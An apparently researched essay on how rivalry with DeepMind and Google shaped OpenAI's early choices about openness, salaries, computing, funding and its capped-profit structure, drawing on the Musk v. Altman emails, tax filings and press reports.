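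In a draft answer included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Brockman wrote that OpenAI would always do whatever was likely to benefit the world most. In the short term that meant giving away its research, but later it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". OpenAI would give away all the benefits of its research in any case. Brockman did not mention recruitment, and Musk thought the answer sounded good.

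His distinction between research and benefits matters for the race. A laboratory that publishes its research helps its rivals catch up. If it credibly promises to share the benefits, its rivals lose less by coming second, and the promise doesn't speed up anyone's work. OpenAI later wrote on its mission page that it would not keep information private for private benefit, but that it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. OpenAI would still decide whether a concern was about safety or competition.

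### Bostrom's analysis

Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), which the journal *Global Policy* accepted in 2017, was the first thorough academic treatment of the question. Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* Alexander had drawn on, thanked all three founders of DeepMind for their comments on the paper. He observed that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu presented their latest work at conferences and sometimes released code, so OpenAI was adding to openness that largely existed already. One reason he gave for this openness is that good researchers want to publish because it builds their reputations, so a laboratory that wants the best ones has to let them. This supports Sutskever's remark about recruitment.

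He thought openness was mostly good in the near term because it would spread useful techniques sooner. Over a somewhat longer period, he thought the field would plausibly move faster if one laboratory shared more of its basic research, although he cited an economic model in which this can discourage enough commercial research to slow progress. He expected a little more openness to have at most a modest effect on when advanced AI arrived. He was more worried about how close together the competitors would be when it did.

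A calculation in one of his footnotes shows why openness would bring them closer. Suppose building an AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher comes up with any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. Someone working alone for *y* years has a probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*) of finding a particular idea, and *p*^*k* of finding them all. For a team of *n* people, the probability of finding a particular idea rises to *q* = 1 − e^(−*nry*), so the team is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely as the individual to find them all.

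As an invented example, suppose *r* is 0.1 and a team of ten competes with one person for a year. If each must find three ideas without outside help, the team is about 290 times as likely to succeed. If other people have already published two of the ideas, the team is less than 7 times as likely. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, but it shows how secrecy favours big laboratories and publication improves the chances of small ones.

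With more teams near the front, the leader may no longer be free to pause, which was the appeal of having a single project. Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the AI is finished. A team with a two-year lead can do that work and still finish first, but a team with a two-month lead might be overtaken by a less careful one. A mechanism that makes the AI a hundred times slower poses the same problem. Having more teams also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. These problems can arise without a sudden jump in capability, as long as being first matters so much that the leader is unwilling to lose its place.

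Bostrom agreed with Musk and Altman that openness would make it less likely that one developer monopolised the benefits of AI. But he doubted that having many AIs would keep people safe. If laboratories build their systems from the same public code, the systems may all have the same flaw. Defence may also fail to keep up with attack. Somebody might cheaply engineer a destructive microbe, for example, that everyone else could stop only at enormous cost. Both are objections to Altman's answer about Dr. Evil, and they too would apply if AI improved slowly. Bostrom's last objection does depend on a sudden jump in capability. If hardware was plentiful and one last idea would set off that jump, anybody might have the idea, so he thought openness could even help a small group seize control.

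His conclusions differed according to what a laboratory shared:

| What a laboratory shares | What Bostrom expected as advanced AI approached |
|---|---|
| Scientific ideas and source code | Closer competition, with less room to pause or accept a slower but safer system |
| Safety methods | Probably good in both the short and the long term |
| Goals | Probably good in both the short and the long term |
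| How capable its systems are | Better preparation by governments and others, though in one mathematical race model this knowledge makes the race worse |

Sharing science and code also lets outsiders examine an AI. Their scrutiny may contribute more to safety than to speed, because builders can more easily fool themselves about whether their AI is safe than about whether it works. Bostrom still thought closer competition would, on balance, increase the risk of a catastrophe for humanity.

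He did describe one way openness could calm a race. If developers expect to share fully in the benefits of AI even when somebody else builds it first, they have less reason to put speed before safety and can cooperate more easily. Publishing freely now might help by committing laboratories to share later. But this could have calmed DeepMind only if Hassabis believed OpenAI would keep its promise. In private, Sutskever was treating publication as something OpenAI could give up when it chose.

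Safety researchers continued to disagree, as Viktoriya Krakovna reported in *Clopen AI* (2016). She thought many people were right to fear concentrated power over AGI. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that OpenAI's published results would help create more competitors to DeepMind, some of which might care less about safety than either laboratory.

### Karpathy's objection

Karpathy raised a different problem on 31 January 2018, in an email to Musk about OpenAI's chances against Google. If OpenAI couldn't seriously compete but kept doing its research in the open, he wrote, it might be "making things worse" and helping Google "for free", because Google could easily copy any advance and apply it at scale. He thought the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s and that compute, data and infrastructure drove most progress. On that view, a new idea is of little use to a laboratory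 without the computers to exploit it, and publishing it helps whichever laboratory has the most.

This objection assumes only that ideas are easy to copy and computing power is hard to match. It holds even without a sudden jump or any conflict between speed and safety. Sutskever had been pleased when DeepMind used one of OpenAI's algorithms in 2017, but by Karpathy's reasoning, such copying helped a rival with more computing power.

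Karpathy's worry was also the opposite of Alexander's and Bostrom's. They feared that openness would shrink the leader's advantage and leave it no time for caution. If Karpathy was right, openness would increase Google's advantage and give it more time to be careful if it chose to. Someone who trusted Hassabis might even have welcomed this. Whether it was harmful depended on the founders' original judgement that Google would be a bad winner.

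OpenAI could also use the ideas that other laboratories published. In an email earlier that day, Karpathy had told Musk that Google had 83 papers among the submissions to a leading AI conference, while the top universities had 20 to 30 each. OpenAI could read all of them, so it had a lot to lose if the big laboratories stopped publishing. Brockman told Musk that night that OpenAI should provide a public good to researchers and keep "the other actors honest and open via leading by example". He gave no evidence that Google published because OpenAI did, and Google had been publishing before OpenAI existed.

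In the same email Brockman played down OpenAI's own paper count by saying "we don't encourage paper writing". Just over two years earlier, he and Sutskever had promised to strongly encourage publication, though that included blog posts and code as well as papers. Musk forwarded Karpathy's email to Sutskever and Brockman a few hours later and called it "exactly right". When OpenAI announced in its Charter that April that it expected to publish less, it cited safety and security rather than the free help that publishing gave Google.

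## How DeepMind's lead shaped OpenAI's hiring, computing and money

Sutskever had defended openness partly as a way to hire. OpenAI also had to pay its staff and buy them computers, and its founders often had DeepMind or Google in mind when doing so. A rival creates speed pressure when it leads a laboratory to move sooner, spend more or hire faster than it otherwise would. OpenAI's founders looked to competitors even when setting their headline budget. Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million, according to Metz and Ghaffary (2024) in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*. Musk told them to announce a $1 billion commitment because the smaller figure would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending".

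### The counteroffers and the pay rise

At 11:30 on the morning of OpenAI's launch, 11 December 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had "just got word" that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI massive counteroffers the next day "to try to kill it". He added that DeepMind's people were already cornering recruits at NIPS, a large AI conference. Altman asked whether Musk objected to raising everyone's annual pay by $100,000 to $200,000. Musk first asked whether Sutskever had given a solid yes, and offered to call anyone who was wavering. Sutskever gave his word within the hour.

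Brockman described the outcome in a February 2016 email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. OpenAI had offered the founding researchers $175,000 each. The day after the launch, it raised every salary to $275,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers. DeepMind caused this decision more clearly than any other in the emails. Altman had named DeepMind, he and Brockman acted within about a day, and they had little other reason to give a 57% raise to people who had just accepted the lower figure.

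It is less clear that DeepMind ever made the offers. Altman was repeating what somebody had told him, and no later email mentions a counteroffer from DeepMind. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* took his message as a sign that DeepMind did not welcome the competition. That is likely, but the message is direct evidence only of what Altman believed.

Brockman's email also contains the only DeepMind salary in the correspondence, an offer of $250,000 a year in total to John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founding researchers. Schulman thought he could easily get $300,000, and his new OpenAI salary of $275,000 was halfway between the two. Founders also received 0.25% of the stock in each group of companies that Y Combinator funded while they were there. At the rate Brockman used to value such stock, that was worth roughly another $260,000 a year, though nobody could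 sell it for about eight years. If Schulman believed that valuation, even OpenAI's original package was better than DeepMind's offer.

The other figures on Brockman's list were much higher, and none of them came from DeepMind:

- Facebook had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba, another founding researcher, about $1.25 million a year.
- Facebook was paying Andrew Tulloch, whom OpenAI hoped to hire, $800,000 a year, much of it in stock.
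- Google was paying Ian Goodfellow, another target, $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock.
- Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash.

Brockman asked whether OpenAI should keep its nearly flat salaries or raise its offers when candidates negotiated. Musk answered the next day that OpenAI should offer more, because without the best people in the world it would "get whipped by Deepmind". He added that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress.

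Three days earlier, Musk had also linked hiring to speed. He asked for a "high sense of urgency" and for a significant result within six to nine months that would make the best researchers take notice, even if it was not a great breakthrough. But he agreed that rushing to hire weak people would do no good. Sutskever did not promise to go faster, and replied that the existing staff could produce a conventionally significant result in that time but that changing the field would be harder and take longer.

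Musk's answer may have changed what OpenAI paid Goodfellow. Brockman had planned to give him the founders' package, which included a salary of $275,000. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which reproduces figures from the non-profit's tax filings, lists his pay for 2016 as $808,243. Cade Metz reported in the New York Times in April 2018 that this figure included a signing bonus and that Goodfellow had started only in March 2016. But Goodfellow had been working at Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, and Brockman expected Google to fight for him. Musk's fear of DeepMind may therefore have raised OpenAI's bid against a different part of Google, where Goodfellow was working again by January 2018.

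The filings otherwise match Brockman's account well. They list Schulman at exactly $275,000 for 2016 and Vicki Cheung, another founding member, at $297,917, which is thirteen months' pay at the same rate. Brockman, who had marked himself as a special case, received $175,000. Sutskever, another special case, received $1.9 million, including a signing bonus. His pay fell to $748,908 in 2017 and $175,000 in 2018.

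Even the $1.9 million OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever was less than he had been offered elsewhere. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026) reported his testimony that he had turned down a $6 million salary at Google. The Independent's *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* quotes him saying in 2018 that he and others had refused offers several times larger than the ones they accepted. OpenAI was raising its pay but was still among the lower bidders for the best people.

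OpenAI would probably have had to pay well even without DeepMind, because Facebook and Apple would still have been bidding. By 2018, according to the *Schedule O* attached to OpenAI's tax return for that year, a committee of disinterested directors set its leaders' pay using "comparability data", meaning figures for similar jobs elsewhere. Under that procedure, high salaries in the rest of the industry would raise leaders' pay at OpenAI whether or not anyone was racing. DeepMind in particular affected when OpenAI first raised pay and how much Musk was willing to pay.

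### Why OpenAI wanted more processors

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people and that massive clusters, though "very worth getting", played a less important role. Sixteen months later he was asking for ten times as many GPUs within one or two months.

His reason, given in his memo of 12 June 2017, was that big, quick experiments now drove progress. Extra machines used to let a laboratory run more experiments at the same time, but not finish any one of them sooner. Once engineers could split an experiment across machines, one that would take a single machine 1,000 days could finish in about ten days on a hundred. Each of OpenAI's experiments with the game Dota 2 already used more than a thousand processor cores, and he expected the full version of the game to need experiments at least ten times larger.

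A month later, in a memo called "The business of building AGI", he wrote that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. When training takes longer, he argued, researchers lose track of what they were trying and cannot improve the model, and when it takes less time, they use a bigger one. The largest experiment that fits into ten days therefore limits what a laboratory is likely to discover, and more processors raise that limit. He compared AI with physics, where cleverness cannot make up for a particle accelerator that is too small.

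He then asked for OpenAI's cluster to grow from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. He put the purchase at no more than $12 million, with running costs of $5 million to $6 million over the next year. The purchase alone could cost more than the $11.2 million that OpenAI had spent on everything in 2016. He also gave estimates of what the competition had:

| Laboratory | Sutskever's estimate of its GPUs, July 2017 | Compared with OpenAI's 600 | Compared with the 5,000 he wanted |
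|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | About 100,000 | 167 times as many | 20 times as many |
| Facebook's AI laboratory | 15,000 to 20,000 | 25 to 33 times | 3 to 4 times |
| DeepMind, for AlphaGo | 5,000, rented from Google Brain | 8 times | The same number |

These are a rival's guesses. Sutskever had worked at Google until 2015, so he was better placed to guess than most outsiders. But he did not give his sources, and he was writing to a donor whom he wanted to spend more. He had also heard that when people at Google Brain trained neural networks, they used up DeepMind's quotas. If true, DeepMind was short of computing power, and Musk was wrong to picture Hassabis controlling all of Google's machines.

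By Sutskever's own reasoning, the total for Google Brain also overstates the gap. He thought progress came from large single experiments, and the best published example he mentioned was Facebook's efficient training of one image-recognition model on 256 GPUs. OpenAI had more than twice that many. Google could run far more experiments at once, but he considered that much less useful.

Sutskever also estimated that DeepMind allowed each researcher 50 GPUs for exploratory work. OpenAI's 600 GPUs came to about 11 for each of its 55 employees. Even if every employee had been a researcher, OpenAI would have needed 2,750 GPUs to match DeepMind's allowance, so the request for 5,000 went well beyond catching up on exploratory work. The request matched the number of GPUs DeepMind rented for AlphaGo, though Sutskever did not give that as his reason.

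The memos contain good reasons for wanting the machines that have nothing to do with DeepMind. OpenAI had projects it could not finish without them, and it had been looking for cheap computing since 2016. That September, Altman negotiated with Microsoft for $60 million of computing for $10 million over three years, and Musk objected to having to promote Microsoft's products. Nobody in that exchange mentioned DeepMind. Sutskever also treated Google and Facebook partly as sources of evidence. Their results had convinced him that large experiments worked, which a laboratory can learn from others without fearing them.

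But he also wanted OpenAI to have the best results in AI every year and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He hoped to get exclusive access to the chips of a start-up called Cerebras, which he thought would put OpenAI far ahead of the competition. The only advantage of exclusive access over ordinary access is that it keeps the chips from competitors, since both give a laboratory the same computing power.

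Sutskever's hardware forecast supports the same conclusion. He expected AI chips to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. If so, OpenAI could have waited a year and bought the same computing power for about a tenth of the price. Buying at once made sense only if OpenAI would lose something by waiting, such as its place in the field, the impressive results it needed for fundraising, or a year of useful research. Sutskever did not distinguish between these losses, but the first two depend on how OpenAI compared with other laboratories.

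On 13 July, the day after the second memo, Brockman reported that Musk had told them to do what they needed to do about GPUs. No email shows whether OpenAI ever reached 5,000. In December 2018, three years after its founders had set out to balance Google, OpenAI was still renting computers from it, and Altman told Musk that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft. A company determined to stop OpenAI might have refused to serve it, so Google either did not see OpenAI as that kind of threat or did not let the rivalry interfere with selling computing.

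### The forecasts behind the urgency

Sutskever felt urgency largely because he thought the goal was close. In the July memo he predicted that within three years robotics would be "completely solved", AI would prove a long-standing unproven theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and chatbots would be convincing. By July 2020, robotics was far from solved and AIs were not consistently winning programming competitions. The chatbot prediction came closest, but OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022.

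He also made short-range predictions, some of which can be checked against later emails. On 20 July 2017 he wrote that a robot hand, which had just solved a Rubik's cube in simulation, would solve a real one in September. In December 2018 Altman was still planning that demonstration for the following quarter. Sutskever had also promised that by the end of August 2017 OpenAI would completely solve the problem of adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a program misreads them but a person would not. Sixteen months later Altman still only hoped for a system that never made an image-classification mistake a human wouldn't. The prediction that OpenAI's program would beat every human at one-against-one Dota 2 within a month came true.

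Sutskever's predictions were therefore most accurate for a computer game, where OpenAI could generate endless practice, and least accurate for physical robots. His errors also made AGI look closer than it was, which made a few months' lead seem more valuable. He may have been sincere, since researchers often expect their own projects to go well. But his optimism also helped OpenAI ask for money, and OpenAI committed itself to growth partly because of it.

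He was more accurate about cost than about timing. He expected the hardware for AGI to cost less than $10 billion, an enormous sum for a laboratory of 55 people to be discussing. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) presents the early arguments about money as a preview of the boom in data centre construction that followed.

### From donations to investors

The tax filings show how quickly OpenAI's costs moved away from pay. Subtracting wages from total spending gives these figures, in millions of dollars:

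| Year | Total spending | Wages | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 11.2 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| 2017 | 28.7 | 14.6 | 14.0 |
| 2018 | 51.5 | 13.2 | 38.4 |

MIT Technology Review's *AI experts' salaries are topping $1 million* concluded from the 2016 filing that a laboratory should set aside most of its budget for wages. Two years later, wages were only about a quarter of OpenAI's spending. Spending on "everything else" had grown eightfold. That category includes rent and benefits as well as computing, but the growth fits Sutskever's plan to spend much more on hardware every year.

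According to ProPublica, OpenAI received about $97 million in contributions from 2016 to 2018, far less than the $1 billion it had announced. The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million* reported that Musk later testified he had given $38 million. Counted by the year they were pledged, donations fell from about $53 million in 2017 to about $30 million in 2018, the year Musk left. This drop does not appear in the yearly totals because $20 million that a donor pledged in 2017 arrived in 2018. The filings do not name the donors, so it is uncertain how much of the drop was due to Musk.

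The argument over money reached a crisis on 31 January 2018. That afternoon Karpathy sent Musk the conference figures showing Google far ahead in research papers. Forty-two minutes later Musk forwarded them to OpenAI's leaders and wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He thought everyone except Google would become irrelevant without immediate and dramatic action. He called the board very weak and threatened to reduce his involvement to almost nothing. The speed of his reply suggests that the figures prompted it, but he also wrote that he had been unhappy with OpenAI's management for months.

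Brockman replied that night with a plan for OpenAI to build its own AI hardware and a massive data centre, and to grow its staff to 300 by the end of 2019 and 900 by the end of 2020. In July Sutskever had planned for only 200 people by January 2020. Brockman also reported that wealthy people had some appetite for donating to OpenAI and a "very large appetite" for investing in it, but a non-profit could accept only donations.

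Karpathy doubted that expansion would be enough. He guessed that DeepMind's costs, excluding computing, might have doubled since 2016 to half a billion dollars a year. Google's parent company made a profit of about $20 billion in 2016, so it could afford this even if DeepMind earned nothing. OpenAI spent $28.7 million in 2017, including computing, which was about one-seventeenth of Karpathy's guess for DeepMind.

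He considered turning OpenAI into a business, but worried that a product would distract from research and that investors would push OpenAI in the wrong directions. Instead he proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. OpenAI's researchers would help Tesla finish a self-driving system in two or three years, Tesla would sell many more vehicles, and the revenue would pay for AI research on Google's scale. He could see nothing else that might raise that much money within a decade. Musk agreed, but thought that even with Tesla, OpenAI had only a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google.

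Karpathy worked for Tesla and Musk ran it, so both stood to gain from the plan. They were also wrong that there was no other source of money, since Microsoft later invested billions. OpenAI's leaders resisted the merger, and Musk left the board in February. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports Altman's view that Musk left because he had lost confidence in OpenAI's chances. It also reports Altman's testimony that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead. Google's lead seems to have made Musk both hurry and give up.

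Musk kept writing to OpenAI after he left. In an email of 26 December 2018, he put its chances at "0%. Not 1%" without a dramatic change, and said that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that it needed billions a year immediately. OpenAI had spent $51.5 million that year, so even $2 billion would have been almost forty times as much. In the reply that Internal Tech Emails reproduces, Altman admitted to moving too slowly but claimed "a credible path to get sufficient capital". Musk repeated his rule about overestimating competitors and said Altman was doing the opposite.

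### What caused the capped-profit company

Ten weeks later, on 6 March 2019, Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money but limited their profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would belong to the non-profit, which also controlled the company. Altman added that he was already discussing a further investment of several billion dollars.

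Musk's December email cannot have given OpenAI's leaders the idea for this plan, which was much older. In March 2018 Musk's adviser Zilis told him that Altman was working on a way for large companies to invest with their returns capped at 50 times their investment. In April Altman wanted to start raising the first round within four to six weeks. Musk's email may have made OpenAI's leaders more anxious to finish.

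OpenAI also needed the money to cover its running costs. Altman told Musk in December 2018 that OpenAI should have enough for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. At the end of that month the non-profit had assets of $25.9 million and debts of $23.8 million, and it was spending about $1 million a week. Altman must have been counting on money that had not yet arrived. Without new funds, OpenAI would have had to shrink, whatever its competitors were doing.

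OpenAI's founders had already connected a new structure with the cost of hardware before the Dota 2 victory of August 2017. In a letter on 13 July, four weeks before the match, Brockman told Zilis that Musk now thought a non-profit might no longer be the right structure, and that he and Sutskever agreed. A week later Sutskever listed "designing the for-profit structure" among OpenAI's coming tasks. At the 2026 trial, however, Altman and Sutskever both gave the victory a larger role. Altman testified, O'Brien reported, that immediately after it Musk said they needed to get far more capital, and Sutskever said it started the discussion about a for-profit company. The victory may have made Musk impatient, since he called it "the triggering event".

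The founders also had other motives in those talks. Musk wanted majority ownership and control of the company. Brockman at first wanted the founders to have equal shares, and pointed out that Sutskever had given up millions by leaving Google. In their "Honest Thoughts" letter, he and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of a financial return had influenced them. Equity would also make hiring easier, and the 2019 draft listed start-up-style shares for employees as one reason for creating the new company. A year earlier, Brockman had complained that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely because of pay.

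The draft attributes OpenAI's need to grow much faster than planned to "the exponential growth of compute investments in the field", without mentioning DeepMind or Google. That includes rivals' spending, but only as part of a wider trend. Sutskever gave jurors a reason that did not depend on competition. He said the brain is a big computer, so progress in AI requires one too.

If he was right, even a laboratory with no competitors would eventually have needed billions of dollars to build AGI, but it could have raised the money more slowly or waited for cheaper hardware. The rivalry with Google better explains why OpenAI's leaders wanted the money so soon than why they wanted it at all. The rivalry also helped them raise it, because Microsoft was looking for a way to compete with Google in AI research when it decided to invest.

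### Haste and safety

All this is good evidence that OpenAI hurried, and some of it is good evidence that it hurried because of a rival. It is not evidence that OpenAI gave up precautions to move faster. Nobody proposes in the emails to skip a test, move staff from safety to other work, or drop the rule that the board must approve dangerous releases. The emails also don't show how much OpenAI spent on safety in any of these years, so we can't tell from them whether safety research kept pace as the budget grew.

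Early in 2018 OpenAI's leaders let safety staff weigh in on a plan to raise money quickly through an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens. On 21 January, while the plan was still under consideration, Altman told Musk, OpenAI's largest donor, that members of the safety team had many concerns about the offering's unintended effects and that he wanted to let the whole staff comment. OpenAI later dropped the idea. The safety team's objections may not have been decisive, because Musk had also refused to support the offering, which he thought would ruin OpenAI's credibility.

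In the email proposing to expand to 900 people, Brockman also called for more work on safety and rejected a race to the finish. He believed OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. Like the forecast about robots, this was wrong. In 2024 Sutskever left to found Safe Superintelligence, a company whose purpose was to develop advanced AI safely, so he evidently thought much work remained. The optimism could have done harm even if nobody cut corners, because people who expect to solve safety by 2021 have less reason to worry about building AGI soon afterwards.

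The non-profit structure is the strongest candidate for a precaution that OpenAI lost. In drafts of the 2015 announcement, Musk and Altman said that freedom from financial obligations would let OpenAI concentrate on benefiting humanity. By 2019 it had taken on obligations to investors in order to grow faster. Anyone who considers the profit motive a danger in AI development can fairly say that OpenAI gave up a safeguard for speed.

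OpenAI's leaders tried to keep part of the safeguard. They capped investors' returns at up to a hundred times their investment, allowed only a minority of the board to hold shares, and barred those members from voting on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. How much protection was lost depends on whether these rules would hold once billions of dollars were at stake, since such large potential returns gave investors a strong reason to test them.

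## How DeepMind responded, and where the two worked together

OpenAI hurried partly because of DeepMind, but there is much less sign that DeepMind hurried because of OpenAI. In a 2026 talk in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said DeepMind was "super chill" in late 2015 and 2016. He said it was a little worried about Sutskever joining OpenAI and tried hard to stop him, but it was far ahead and did not really worry until ChatGPT came out in November 2022. When Mallaby visited Hassabis soon afterwards, Hassabis told him "this is war".

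Mallaby saw the alarm of 2022 but relied on other people's memories to describe the calm of 2016. He interviewed Hassabis and about a hundred other people, though not Altman. Hassabis might prefer to remember that he never took part in a race, but the story is more believable because it hardly flatters him to have ignored the laboratory that later overtook him.

Hassabis was angry about OpenAI because he thought Musk and Hoffman had double-crossed him, but that does not mean he worked any faster. According to Mallaby's biography, he and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as engineering-led, with plenty of brute force and no intelligence. If they thought its methods were crude, they had little reason to copy them.

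Neither Mallaby's talk nor the emails between OpenAI's founders show DeepMind changing an experiment or bringing forward a date because of OpenAI. The best evidence of any reaction is the counteroffers to staff that Altman heard about in December 2015 and the attempt to keep Sutskever. But Sutskever worked at Google Brain, and Google would probably have fought to keep him no matter who was hiring him.

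### Project Mario

During these years DeepMind's founders worked hard to separate from Google, an effort Mallaby calls Project Mario. He told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that he had written a whole chapter about Hassabis's attempts to "spin out" of the company, and that Hassabis disliked it.

DeepMind's founders wanted a legal structure that would keep Google from having sole control of AGI. Their safety board had not met again after August 2015, and two of its outside members had backed a competitor. At a retreat in Scotland in 2017, DeepMind's leaders told staff about a plan to separate from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind had sought the kind of independent structure non-profit groups use, arguing that no single company should control powerful AI. The talks with Google lasted years and ended in 2021 without DeepMind gaining independence.

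This was very close to the reason OpenAI was founded. Independence might have addressed Altman's original worry about Google, but it would not have satisfied Musk, who distrusted Hassabis personally.

Project Mario is also evidence against a race, though not conclusive. Google supplied DeepMind with money and computers, and a laboratory that cared most about beating OpenAI would have been reluctant to risk losing them. The founders may have believed they could keep Google's support after leaving. But their main quarrel was with Google, and it had begun before OpenAI existed.

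Hassabis never left. In August 2026 he stopped running the laboratory and became its chairman and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026).

### What DeepMind spent

DeepMind's accounts help to explain why Google had the stronger hand. All of its revenue in 2017 and 2018 came from other companies in Google's group. In the 2018 accounts, DeepMind described this revenue as fees for technical services. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* (2019) gave these figures, apart from the staff costs for 2017, which come from eFinancialCareers (2019):

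| Year | Staff costs | Revenue | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £200 million | £54.4 million | £302.2 million |
| 2018 | £398 million | £102.8 million | £470.2 million |

DeepMind's total costs, calculated as revenue plus loss, were roughly £357 million in 2017 and £573 million in 2018. An independent DeepMind would have had to find that money elsewhere every year, or persuade Google to keep paying for a laboratory it no longer controlled.

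DeepMind's administration costs, which were mostly pay, rose from £54 million in 2015 to £164 million in 2016, according to City A.M.'s *Google’s DeepMind tripled its multimillion pound spending on artificial intelligence tech talent*. The wage bill was £105 million in 2016, and it almost doubled in each of the next two years.

OpenAI's leaders had a fairly accurate picture of DeepMind's finances. At 2016's average exchange rate, £164 million was about $220 million, so Karpathy's estimate of $250 million was a little high. He could have looked up the actual figure, since Companies House, the British company register, had received the 2016 accounts in October 2017. His other figure, half a billion dollars a year for the team as it stood in early 2018, was a good guess. DeepMind's staff costs for 2018 were about $530 million and its total costs were about $765 million.

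DeepMind's costs tripled in the first full year after OpenAI's founding. OpenAI may have pushed up what DeepMind paid some of its researchers, but it can't explain most of an increase that left DeepMind's 2018 staff costs about forty times OpenAI's wage bill. Google had bought DeepMind only in 2014, AlphaGo had made it famous, and Facebook and Apple were bidding for the same researchers. The totals also don't separate higher pay from more staff, and eFinancialCareers noted that DeepMind did not disclose how many people it employed.

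### AlphaGo and the releases that came in pairs

DeepMind achieved its most famous result, AlphaGo's success at Go, independently of OpenAI. In Go, two players place stones on a board with 361 points, and there are far too many possible games for a computer to search them all. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, so it could look ahead along a small number of lines of play. It learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, two months before OpenAI's launch, and DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016. That March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul.

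Mallaby wrote that DeepMind gathered all the media it could find for the Seoul match and offered a $1 million prize. It wanted to outdo the publicity IBM won in 1997, when its computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. So DeepMind was already staging public contests for its own reasons.

AlphaGo affected OpenAI. Musk sent his email asking for a high sense of urgency just over three weeks after the January announcement. He did not name AlphaGo in the readable part of that email, but three days later he wrote that DeepMind was "obviously making major progress".

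After that the two laboratories sometimes released things so close together that it is tempting to see each as answering the other:

| DeepMind | OpenAI | Gap | Signs of earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 3 December 2016 | Universe, 5 December 2016 | 2 days | DeepMind was using a version of Lab by February 2016; OpenAI released Gym, a simpler toolkit, in April 2016 |
| StarCraft II tools, 9 August 2017 | One-against-one Dota 2 match, 11 August 2017 | 2 days | DeepMind announced its StarCraft project in November 2016; OpenAI began work on Dota 2 the same month |
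| AlphaZero, 5 December 2017 | OpenAI Five, 25 June 2018 | Nearly 7 months | DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017; OpenAI had its one-against-one program by August 2017 |

DeepMind Lab and Universe were both places for AI programs to practise. Lab was a three-dimensional world, built from the code of the shooting game *Quake III Arena*, where programs had to navigate mazes and collect rewards. Universe let a program use ordinary software as a person does, by reading the pixels on a screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. It offered more than a thousand games and other tasks, and OpenAI had obtained permission from several games companies. Neither laboratory could have built its product in two days. Both also had an obvious reason to choose that week, because the NIPS conference opened in Barcelona on 5 December.

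The August 2017 releases were less alike. StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies while seeing only part of the map. DeepMind and the game's maker, Blizzard, released an interface for AI programs, a set of small practice tasks and a large collection of recorded human games. DeepMind was offering other researchers a hard problem, and it admitted that its own first programs could not win a single full game against the easiest opponent built into StarCraft.

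OpenAI claimed a victory in a restricted version of Dota 2, with one player on each side instead of the usual five. According to Sutskever's updates in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, by 12 July its program had beaten OpenAI's best test player, who ranked in the top 30 in North America at this version, but people could still defeat it "by playing weirdly". On 20 July Sutskever reported that this no longer worked, but after the program beat the professional Danil Ishutin on stage in August, other players found odd tactics that defeated it.

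OpenAI chose the date to suit a tournament. Brockman reported on 13 July that Musk had agreed to announce the result around The International, the game's world championship, and wanted the program to play the best member of the winning team. Brockman preferred this to OpenAI's earlier plan to announce beforehand that it had beaten the best player and let the public try the program at the event. He did not mention DeepMind or StarCraft. DeepMind had originally hoped to release its tools early in 2017, so it was behind schedule rather than rushing to release first.

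OpenAI may have chosen its game in reaction to DeepMind. DeepMind announced its StarCraft project on 4 November 2016, the same month OpenAI began work on Dota 2. OpenAI said it chose Dota because the game was popular with online audiences, ran on Linux and had an interface that programs could use. Those reasons are sensible, but a laboratory that wanted its own answer to StarCraft would have looked for much the same things.

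AlphaZero and OpenAI Five were similar only in that both learned by self-play. AlphaZero started with the rules of chess, shogi and Go and no human games. It trained separately for each game, and took about four hours to overtake Stockfish, a leading chess program. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 and drew 72. Critics objected that DeepMind had handicapped Stockfish with a fixed minute per move and too little memory. DeepMind's longer study, published in *Science* in December 2018, used conditions closer to those of a tournament, and AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6.

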